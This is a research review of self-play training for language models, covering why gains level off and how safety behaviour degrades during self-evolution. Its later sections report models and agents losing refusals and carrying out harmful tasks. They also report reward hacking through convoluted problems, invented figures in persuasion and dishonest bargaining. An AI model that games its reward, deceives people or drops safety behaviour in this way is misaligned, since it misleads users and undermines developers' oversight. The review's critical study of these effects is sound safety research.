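These results are compatible because EasyRL's pool of problems stays the same while the model improves. The labels added in later rounds are for problems the model was unsure about earlier, which are harder, so more of the labels are wrong. R-Zero's falling figures also come from questions that changed each round. On its third-round questions alone, accuracy rose from 44.0% with the untrained model to 50.5% with the third-round solver. Both systems became better at answering a fixed set of questions while training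 on less accurate labels.

The main difference is that EasyRL keeps its 2,000 known answers in the training set throughout, whereas R-Zero has none to offset its own mistakes. In the third round, EasyRL's 7-billion-parameter model added only 1,055 new problems, so although about 86% of their labels were wrong, roughly 70% of all the answers it trained on in that round were correct. Without the initial training on the known answers, the final average across mathematics and science benchmarks was 2.0 points lower for the smaller model and 3.5 points lower for the larger one.

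## How large the gains are and why they level off

Wrong labels are only one reason self-training stalls, since it also stalls in systems where a computer checks every answer. This section first covers how much these systems gain and how much of that comes from agents learning together, then why they stall.

### Measuring the gain across studies

The broadest comparison, an August 2026 survey by Zong and colleagues, found that letting a model's partner learn, rather than keeping it fixed, improved results in most settings. Because the papers it covers use different models, benchmarks and scoring methods, the survey compares results only within each paper. The comparison includes only papers that tested the same model on the same tasks with a fixed partner and with that partner also learning. If a paper had several baselines, the researchers chose the one that differed mainly in whether the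 partner learned.

In their survey, Zong and colleagues also tracked how gains develop over time. They stretched every learning curve to the same length, expressed each score as a fraction of the best improvement in that run, and averaged the curves with equal weight for each paper. Further gains became smaller as training went on. However, this method excludes runs that never improved, and researchers often end a run when its scores stop rising, which would make the average curve flatten near the end. The scaling also gives a one-point gain the same weight as a ten-point gain.

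A few papers report enough data to make the comparison in points. One of them, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), describes R-Few, a version of R-Zero that adds some human-written questions. The table shows average scores before training, after training with one role left out, and after training every role. Each row uses different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

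| System and model | Role left out | Untrained | One role left out | All roles trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | Proposer | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | Proposer | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Proposer | 55.3 | 57.9 | 59.9 |
| R-Few, Qwen3-8B-Base | Proposer | 63.3 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| J-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | Judge | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 |

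Training the remaining role added 1.6 to 4.9 points, about a fifth to two-thirds of the total gain. In four of the five cases, it accounted for less than half of the gain.

### Comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

Few papers test whether self-play beats ordinary reinforcement learning when both use the same amount of compute. ECHO, which trains a critic alongside the solver, beat GRPO by about seven points in such a test with Qwen3-4B. Other comparisons use the same model but don't control for compute. Training on SPIRAL's games scored 1.5 points lower than training on mathematics problems with known answers, Dr. Zero roughly matched Search-R1, and Explorer-Zero trailed training on human-written tasks. The benefit of self-play in these cases was that nobody had to write the problems.

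*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer comparison between ordinary reinforcement learning and a self-play system called SGS. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was given a fixed set of 3,323 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step of a proof. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model attempts each statement eight times per round and learns from the proofs that pass. SGS adds a proposer that writes an easier, related problem for each statement not yet proved. A third copy of the model, called the Guide, scores each new problem for relevance and clarity.

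They tuned three reinforcement-learning algorithms, chose the best as the baseline, and compared the methods by the number of outputs generated. To estimate where each would level off, they fitted the curve

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_C$ is the share of statements proved after $C$ outputs, $R_0$ is the starting share and $A$ is the ceiling. The other two constants set the curve's midpoint and steepness. SGS had an estimated ceiling of 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues describe as 7% higher than the baseline's, and it passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

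The SGS results are good evidence that self-play can find proofs that ordinary training misses, but two of the main comparisons overstate its advantage. SGS proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that the baseline never proved, but it generated eight million outputs and the baseline generated four million. It also proved more statements than a 671-billion-parameter version of the model, but the larger model had only four attempts at each statement, while the smaller one had about 1,600 and was training on the same statements. The results measure success on the training problems, so they don't show how well SGS would do on new ones.

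### Evidence from larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and within that range gains don't change consistently with size. Absolute Zero gained more with larger coding models, while R-Zero gained less with the larger of its two Qwen models. R-Few raised the average over nine benchmarks by 8.8 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and by 6.8 with the 8-billion-parameter one, although its lead over R-Zero was larger with the 8-billion-parameter model, at 3.0 points compared with 2.5. Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models are better at self-evolution.

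SPADE gained 8.1 points with a 30-billion-parameter model, more than with either of its smaller models, although the 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. Avalon-M1 and Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm use much larger models, but neither system's results establish how much co-evolution adds at that scale. Avalon-M1 has no reported comparison with a version in which some agents stayed fixed, and Agent Swarm trained only its orchestrator.

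### When improvement stops

The number of rounds before a method peaks varies widely between experiments. R-Zero peaked after two rounds in the J-Zero experiments. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it peaked after three rounds in *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) and after nine in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Research groups use rounds of different lengths, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of how much training a method can use.

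Dr. Zero's results are similarly mixed. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as peaking early and then declining, but its search scores rose over three rounds in the later audit that found false agreement.

A method that is still improving when an experiment ends may decline later. R-Diverse, a modified R-Zero, improved through all five rounds in its developers' tests. Wang and colleagues ran it for 15 rounds, and its accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 49.9% in the eighth, then fell to 45.5%. SGS, by contrast, was still proving new statements after 200 rounds, and the share it could prove in eight fresh attempts had also risen steadily. Unlike R-Zero and R-Diverse, it has a proof checker and a fixed list of unsolved problems to aim at.

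### Repetition behind new wording

Li and colleagues trace R-Zero's decline to repetition that its penalty misses. The penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so the proposer can avoid it by reusing a question from an earlier round or by writing questions that look different but need the same method. For example, one question might give the number of heads and legs in a yard of chickens and rabbits, and another the number of vehicles and wheels in a car park of motorcycles and cars. These need the same method, since both lead to the same pair of equations.

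To detect this, they have a coding model turn each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names. A second model converts each program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. They measure repetition within a round by the average similarity between its questions, and repetition across rounds by each question's similarity to earlier ones.

Both measures rose during R-Zero's training, even as its wording penalty fell. GPT-4o also compared each new question with the three most similar earlier ones, and classified 71% of R-Zero's questions as repeats at first and 84% later.

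R-Diverse keeps a memory of earlier questions and subtracts a penalty from the proposer's reward:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[m_{\max} - 0.5\right]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[m_{\text{mean}} - 0.25\right]_+$$

Here $m_{\max}$ is the question's similarity to its closest match in memory, $m_{\text{mean}}$ is its average similarity to everything there, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. A question with a closest match of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 gets a penalty of 0.25, half the largest possible difficulty reward. R-Diverse also measures repetition within a batch by method instead of wording. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training set so that the solver keeps its earlier skills.

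With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. R-Zero reached 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9, close to its starting score. With the 8-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse ended at 56.5 and R-Zero at 53.1. Removing the memory component from R-Diverse lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1.

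These results suggest that repetition contributes to the decline. It is probably not the whole cause, because R-Diverse's scores rose every round even though GPT-4o still judged 53% of its questions to be repeats at the end of the run. R-Diverse's reuse of old questions also suggests that some repetition is useful practice.

### Running out of learnable information

Two 2026 papers propose a more general explanation, that a loop improves only while its data contains something the model can still learn. Both use the term *learnable information gain* but measure different things.

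Liu and colleagues start from the shortest possible description of a dataset, which has two parts: a model that predicts the data, and a record of what the model fails to predict. They look for the model $P$ that minimises the total length,

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the model's description and $X$ is the data. The first term represents structure that can be learned, and its value for the best model is called *epiplexity*. The second represents what still looks random. A single digit repeated a million times scores low on both terms. A million random digits have almost no structure to learn, so nearly all of their description falls in the second term. Useful training data has a large first term. The amount depends on the learner, since $P$ must fit within a fixed size and computing time, and a pattern that a large model can learn may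 look like noise to a small one.

Epiplexity is estimated by training a model on the data and adding up how much easier each token becomes to predict. A token that takes 5 bits to encode when it first appears in training and 2 bits after training contributes 3 bits.

Liu and colleagues measured the learnable information in the three kinds of programming problem used in Absolute Zero. Problems that asked for a program matching given inputs and outputs contained much more than those that asked for an input or an output. Stronger proposers produced problems with more of it. As solvers grew larger, the measured amount first rose and then fell, which Liu and colleagues attribute to larger models memorising the data. During self-play, the amount fluctuated instead of growing, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became more alike.

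The experiments are small, and they don't test the central claim. Testing it would require raising the learnable information in one run, holding it down in another, and comparing how long each kept improving. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that epiplexity is a new measure with little validation, and that not all learnable structure helps with the task.

Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure that a developer can track during training. After each round, they train a small language model with 160 million parameters on that round's questions and answers. They then compare how hard the next round's text is for it to predict:

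$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1}),$$

where $D_t$ is the data from round $t$ and $\bar{\ell}$ is the small model's average prediction loss per token. If the loss is 1.2 on the old round and 1.5 on the new one, the gain is 0.3. If the small model matched the earlier data perfectly, the gain would equal

$$C_t = \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1}),$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution that round $t$'s text comes from. The KL divergence measures how far that distribution has moved since the previous round, and the entropy $H$ measures how varied it is. Identical rounds have a gain of zero.

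The ATRI system stops training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. Until then, it gives more weight to outputs that the small model scores as unusual. In 15-round runs of six existing methods, the gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

In those runs, the stopping rule would have chosen versions with an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% at the end of training. Choosing versions by their accuracy on a held-out set of problems would have done slightly better, at 47.0%, so the rule is mainly useful where no answer key exists. After a switch from mathematics to programming, the rule's warning came two rounds too late, but retraining the small model on the new task fixed the delay.

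With Qwen3-4B-Base, ATRI averaged 53.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.6 for R-Diverse. It scored 50.2 without either of its components and 52.5 with the stopping rule alone. Most of ATRI's benefit therefore came from ending training before performance declined, which doesn't extend the improvement. Adding outside questions similar to those the model got wrong raised the score by another 2.1 points.

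The measure detects novelty rather than learnability, so a round of gibberish would score a high gain because it is hard to predict. It works as a warning in these runs because their data became more uniform. In a basic version of the loop, accuracy fell from 43.0% in the fourth round to 28.9% in the fifteenth, and the average number of different correct solutions found in eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4. According to the paper, that loop used known answers, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the decline.

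The size of that decline is less certain. The same untrained model scored 68% on MATH-500 in the paper's main comparison, well above any score in these runs. The scoring methods evidently differed, and some of the decline may reflect changes in how the model wrote its answers.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a loop with no outside signal cannot add information about the skill being trained. Such a loop may still improve the model, because a model may contain the information needed to solve a problem but fail to use it, and practice can make that knowledge easier to apply. The result also doesn't cover systems with an external verifier, such as a Lean checker, which gives the model information each time it accepts or rejects a proof.

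### Problems that exploit the reward

A proposer can also keep producing new problems that teach nothing useful. Wang and colleagues cite the SGS experiments for this explanation, which Bailey and colleagues call reward hacking. The proposer's reward in SGS has two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

The first part of the reward follows Absolute Zero's difficulty formula, but is also zero for the easiest 30% of problems in the batch. The second part is the Guide's score. The two are multiplied, so a difficult problem receives little reward if the Guide scores it low for being irrelevant or convoluted.

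When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide's score, the proposer learned to write long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". Such statements made up more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These problems were solvable and suitably difficult, so they earned high rewards. The solver had more material to train on than in the full system but proved fewer of the target statements.

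Removing the Guide lowered the estimated ceiling modestly, from 67.1% to 65.5%. The estimate changed by about as much when Bailey and colleagues left out the last 30% of the training data, so the ceilings alone are weak evidence that the Guide helps. The full system's lead at every point in training is stronger evidence. Even without the Guide, though, self-play clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning.

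Telling the proposer which problems to aim at mattered more. Without a target statement or Guide score, it still wrote many difficult problems, but the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Chen and Li address the same drift toward artificially complex theorems in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026). They treat theorems as points in a network and prove that, if the network is well connected, a proposer that moves through it at random can make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. To discourage needless complexity, they propose choosing theorems that increase a measure of diversity based on the links between neighbouring theorems.

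R-Zero shows a similar pattern in ordinary language. Yu and colleagues found that the variety of word pairs in its questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose, but only as the questions became extremely long, and longer text contains more different word pairs. The questions also became harder, which they attribute to length rather than deeper reasoning, but length and difficulty rose together and the experiment doesn't separate them.

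The solver can cause a plateau too. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, it soon gave nearly the same answer every time. Most problems then had a success rate of 0 or 1, so the proposer earned no reward and stopped learning. SGS avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time.

### Adding human-written questions

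R-Few tries to prevent both repetition and needless length by showing the proposer zero to five human-written questions each time it writes a new one. The solver trains on both human-written and generated questions, using only those of middling difficulty, as in R-Zero. The human-written questions come from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions taken from the web. R-Few uses either 1% of them (about 2,300) or 5% (about 11,600).

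The table gives the average over nine benchmarks. General-Reasoner trained on the full WebInstruct collection, and SPICE draws its questions from documents.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few slightly outperformed General-Reasoner while using a twentieth of the human-written questions, but it remained 3.6 points behind with the smaller one. R-Few's questions stayed about as long and as varied throughout training. Human-written questions from one subject generally helped most in that subject, so developers can use them to steer what the model learns.

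It is less clear how much of R-Few's improvement over R-Zero comes from better self-play. R-Few's solver trains directly on thousands of human-written questions that R-Zero's solver does not use, and neither the main comparison nor the ablations include a solver trained only on those questions. SPICE did better with the smaller model without any human-written questions, which suggests that outside material can help in other forms.

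### Whether the proposer needs to learn

If most of the gain remains when the proposer is fixed, developers might do better not to train it, since a fixed proposer takes less compute and can't learn to exploit its reward. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solves Olympiad-level problems in Lean, uses a fixed Gemini model to write practice problems when it trains on a difficult target problem.

In the SGS experiments, the system with a fixed proposer beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write, and fewer useful ones remained. Training the proposer gave better results, even without the Guide and despite the convoluted problems that followed. Training the proposer also helped in R-Few, where keeping it fixed lowered the mathematics average by 3.0 points and the general-reasoning average by 1.5.

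A fixed proposer that saw the unsolved statements did better than a trained one that didn't. So rewarding the proposer for difficulty mattered less than showing it what the solver needed to learn. For a short run, a capable fixed proposer with good targets or source documents may provide most of the benefit. Co-evolution becomes more valuable in longer runs, once the solver has learned what a fixed proposer can teach, if the reward also favours problems relevant to the goal.

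## How safety behaviour changes as agents train themselves

Longer runs also give a model more time to change in ways that its reward doesn't measure. Developers usually teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests near the end of its training. If they then let it train itself on programming or mathematics, the reward depends only on correct answers, not on whether the model still refuses those requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the word *misevolution* and looked for it by comparing agents' safety before and after they changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflows.

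### Absolute Zero before and after training

Shao and colleagues' main test of weight changes covered four released Absolute Zero models and the Qwen2.5 models they started from. The Absolute Zero models had trained by writing and solving small programming problems. Three of the four benchmarks contain harmful requests on many subjects and are scored by the percentage of replies that a judge model rated safe. The fourth, RedCode-Gen, contains requests for malicious software such as viruses and ransomware, and is scored by the percentage the model refused. The researchers ran RedCode-Gen only on the two coding models.

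| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. The smallest drop on HarmBench was 4.5 points, or 18 of 400 requests, which would be weak evidence on its own. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, so its drops of 5.7 to 9.4 points are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of requests. On RedCode-Gen, the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one.

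The benchmarks define safety differently. HEx-PHI grades each reply from 1 to 5, and Shao and colleagues counted every reply below 5 as safe, even those graded 4, which contain explicitly prohibited content. RedCode-Gen counts only clear refusals as safe, so a model's score falls even if it replies with code that doesn't work. The coding models had almost stopped refusing, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how dangerous their code was.

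Shao and colleagues repeated the training with the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe responses trended downward in both models, and they conclude that the damage builds up gradually. However, they smoothed the published curves, and smoothing about twenty measurements can make a sudden drop look gradual. A gradual loss would be easier to manage, because a developer could stop training once the loss passed a limit. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review, however, describes research that found that small losses accumulate until safety behaviour collapses.

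### A computer-use agent that stopped refusing

SEAgent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. During training, another model gives it tasks that get harder as it improves. Shao and colleagues compared the trained agent with its starting model, UI-TARS-7B-DPO, on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks. In some cases the user gives a harmful instruction, and in others the danger is in the environment, such as a phishing page.

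The agent completed the unsafe action in 55.3% of cases, up from 39.5%. The rate rose in eight of the ten categories, including phishing websites (from 18.2% to 71.4%) and multimedia tasks (from 60.0% to 91.7%). It stayed at zero for social media and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for tasks involving reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs.

The starting model explicitly refused some harmful instructions that the trained agent carried out. In one case, the user wanted to put a horrific picture and a menacing caption into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. The trained agent opened an image editor and typed the caption.

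Some of the increase in completed unsafe actions may be due to greater competence, since a more capable agent can finish more of the harmful tasks it attempts. On ordinary tasks, training raised SEAgent's success rate from 13.0% to 40.5% in a code editor and from 11.8% to 35.3% in a media player. But competence doesn't explain the lost refusals, and attempts at unsafe actions, whether or not they succeeded, also rose in most categories.

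The category figures are rough because each category has so few cases. The 18.2% is probably 2 of 11, and the 71.4% is probably 5 of 7 or 10 of 14. The number of cases therefore seems to have changed between the two tests, so the percentages may not describe the same set of cases.

### Similar losses without new weights

An agent can also start refusing less often even if its weights don't change. SE-Agent, which is unrelated to SEAgent, solves programming problems and writes down strategies for later use. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. They then gave the model RedCode-Gen's requests with and without the strategies in its prompt.

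The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategy notes and 54.4% with them, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the notes, the agent neither refused nor produced what the benchmark counts as a successful attack. The notes came from ordinary programming work and raised the agent's success on the 50 problems from 46% to 60%. A developer could undo the drop in refusals by deleting the notes.

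Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. In a customer service simulation, an agent that remembered past conversations and their ratings behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its rate of unsafe decisions jumped.

Shao and colleagues also let a program called AFlow redesign a workflow around Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to improve its coding scores. After 20 rounds, refusals on RedCode-Gen had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks had risen from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow produced three answers and chose among them. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. Answers to the same request are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows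 how favouring detailed answers can remove most refusals without changing the model.

### Whether self-evolution is the cause

The before-and-after tests show that these models became less safe, but not which part of the training was responsible. Almost any further training might have had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when every example is harmless.

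Shao and colleagues ran a control with the 7-billion-parameter coding model. They collected the problems it had solved correctly during self-play, found nothing harmful in them, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the solutions. This imitation training lowered the safe rate by 18.25 points, from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas self-play had lowered it by 7.0 points, to 63.5%.

They suggest that "optimization pressure" may be the main cause, since the data was harmless. The control shows only that a model can lose safety behaviour without learning from interaction rewards, and that on this material it lost less when it did learn from them. Both versions trained on self-generated problems, so the control cannot show whether such problems do more damage than human-written ones.

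Testing ORZ and SimpleRL-Zoo, the two Qwen2.5-7B models trained on human-collected problems, on the same benchmarks could help show whether self-generated problems cause the loss of safety. If these two models lost as much safety, the self-generated problems would be an unlikely cause. The comparison would need no new training, but the three projects also differ in their algorithms and length of training, which could affect the results.

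The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B are base models, which have not had the training that teaches chat models to refuse. Some of their "safe" replies may have been confused or incomplete. Training that makes a model better at following instructions could turn such replies into harmful answers even if the model had never learned to refuse. This can't explain every result, because SEAgent's starting model did refuse. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training, also became less safe after it trained on planning tasks from AgentGen, a system that writes its own environments and tasks.

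A simpler explanation is the reward itself. Absolute Zero gives its lowest reward to replies in the wrong format, which would include a refusal. A model rarely has reason to refuse a programming problem, but every update still favours attempting the task, and the same weights respond to harmful requests. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) supports this explanation. In experiments of up to 800 steps, it reports that safety fell even when agents learned only from harmless experience, and that experience of carrying out tasks was a key cause of the decline.

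*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* cites another possible reason for the imbalance. Safety behaviour may depend on a few directions in the space of possible weight changes, which continued training easily disturbs, while task skills are more robust. The review concludes that unconstrained self-evolution inherently erodes safety. However, models can become safer in self-play when the reward takes harmful replies into account, as in the contests between attackers and defenders. The results of those contests suggest that leaving safety out of the reward matters more than the model training itself.

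In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) criticise the misevolution study for not tracing failures to particular self-made changes. They test personal assistants that can rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools, but not their weights. Across 48 task sequences, they pair each evolving assistant with a copy that cannot evolve and give both the same later tasks. A judge then decides whether an earlier change caused any failure. Evolving assistants usually completed more tasks, but also had safety failures that their non-evolving copies avoided.

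These results show that such failures happen, but not how common they are, because Das and colleagues revised the tasks to find cases in which the evolving assistant failed and its non-evolving copy did not. That search also partly explains the copies' good record.

A similar paired experiment on weight updates would need three copies of one model that already refuses harmful requests reliably. The copies would train with the same algorithm for the same number of updates, one on human-written problems, one on problems from a fixed proposer and one on problems from a proposer that also learns. The results would point to co-evolution only if the third copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell further than the other two. Each run would need to be repeated several times, and the models would also need tests on harmless requests to distinguish one that completes more requests of every kind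 from one that has lost its ability to recognise harm.

### Rewards for winning an audience

In these experiments the reward did not depend on safety, but a reward can also favour harmful behaviour directly. If customers prefer a sales pitch that exaggerates, a model that learns from their choices will learn to exaggerate. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this in sales, election campaigns and social media.

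The study trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each product description, candidate biography or news article, the model wrote two messages, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who read both messages and each chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of the two messages. Each task used 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

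The audience's weights stayed fixed, so only one agent learned. In tests against its untrained version, Qwen trained with text feedback won 50.5% of choices in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of problem, and the table gives the percentage with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

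| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Elections: figures not in the source | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media: figures not in the source | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Social media: encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

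El and Zou emphasise relative increases. The largest change in their table, 188.6% more disinformation on social media, is an increase from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The 39.6% rise in Qwen's sales misrepresentation is about four more pitches. When they ran the same check three times on the untrained model's pitches, the results ranged from 0.68% to 1.07%, so a difference of four pitches is close to the measurement noise.

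The abstract also combines results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained with the simpler method and the deception figure from Llama trained with text feedback. Its election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures come from a single trained model.

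Success and deception did not always rise together. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales but misrepresented products slightly more often, while Llama gained on social media and invented fewer figures. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience whose members were defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by similar or larger margins than before, and misrepresentation and populist language again increased with both models and both methods. Averaged in the same way, the frequency of invented figures in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. Invented figures on social media rose by 9.2% on average because of one large increase, but fell in the other three cases.

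The measures are also narrow. The disinformation check flags only numbers missing from the source, so it misses other false statements and counts harmless estimates as disinformation. Populist language is not necessarily deceptive, though it may be undesirable. The simulated audience is also unusual because its personalities come from a set of fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

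An experiment with 38 participants supports only one part of the result, that the trained Llama model's persuasiveness carries over to people. They compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The reported significance test overstates the certainty because it treats each choice as independent, although each person made about 24. Real customers might also punish false claims that they later discover.

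As in the misevolution study, the comparison with an untrained model leaves the cause uncertain. A better control would train another copy on messages chosen at random from the same pairs. Fine-tuning would be responsible if that copy invented as many figures, and the audience's preferences would be responsible if it did not.

### Agents that bargain with each other

The closest parallel from 2026 is an independent experiment in which both sides could learn. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to buy and sell everyday goods such as rice and soap. The buyer has a private limit on how much it will pay, and the seller has a private minimum price. In each round both send a message and an offer, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's.

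The reward was the agent's share of the available gain, or zero if there was no deal. Suppose a seller will accept \$1 and a buyer will pay \$2. A price of \$1.80 gives the seller 0.8 and the buyer 0.2. A higher price gives the seller a larger reward, so the seller benefits if the buyer believes the seller's costs are high. The reward had no term for honesty. GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against the agent's own interest).

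The buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35 when only the buyer learned, and the seller's fell by up to 0.72 when only the seller learned. In one version, the trained seller's average price exceeded the most that the goods were worth to the buyer, so the untrained buyer lost money. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained the model in both roles at once. With GRPO, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 and the buyer's barely changed. With CISPO, the seller's fell by 0.43 and the buyer's by 0.12. The agents also closed fewer deals, which reduced their combined gain by up to 14% of the amount available.

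Unlike *Moloch's Bargain*, this experiment includes training against a partner that also changes. Joint training did not produce fair prices or teach the buyer to distrust the seller. The buyer became slightly more trusting when neither side knew the other's limit. The loss of honesty persisted at much higher prices than those used in training, and scores from a second judge, GLM 5.2, showed a change in the same direction.

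It is less clear how much the dishonesty helped the agents. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller kept its advantage but closed far fewer deals. So the buyer had learned to use language to get better prices, while the seller relied mainly on aggressive offers. All the training used one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. To check the honesty ratings, one of the researchers rated just 20 negotiations.

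Agents can mislead each other without this kind of training. Five models that hadn't received it, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had average honesty scores between about 1.1 and 1.4 when they knew something their partner didn't. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied messages between competing businesses run by language models. Most of the misconduct involved false factual claims that the agents could have checked. Misconduct was more common when stock was low or after an agent had received a misleading email, and was unrelated to how capable the models were.

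Training in a market can also improve behaviour if the reward favours good behaviour. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), agents learned with REINFORCE++ to keep prices stable and detect fraudulent sellers. The resulting 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.79 on the project's measure of economic alignment, higher than every frontier model tested. It trained against fixed opponents, so its behaviour against sellers that learn new kinds of fraud is unknown.

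### How much safety the repairs restored

Shao and colleagues tried a different repair for each kind of misevolution. For weights, they took the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model that had started from a base model and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the safe answer in each pair. For memory, they added a warning that past experiences were "for reference only" and that the agent must decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction to avoid unsafe answers to the step that chooses among answers.

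| Change and measure | Before | After evolution | After repair | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: safe replies, HarmBench | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 | 72% |
| Memory: refusals, RedCode-Gen | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 | 28% |
| Workflow: refusals, RedCode-Gen | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 | 24% |

The safety training appears the most effective of the three, but it had the smallest loss to repair, and its recovery amounts to only 13 of HarmBench's 400 requests. It also requires human-labelled data and extra computation. If self-training resumes, the reward does not protect the restored behaviour, so developers might have to repeat the safety training after every round.

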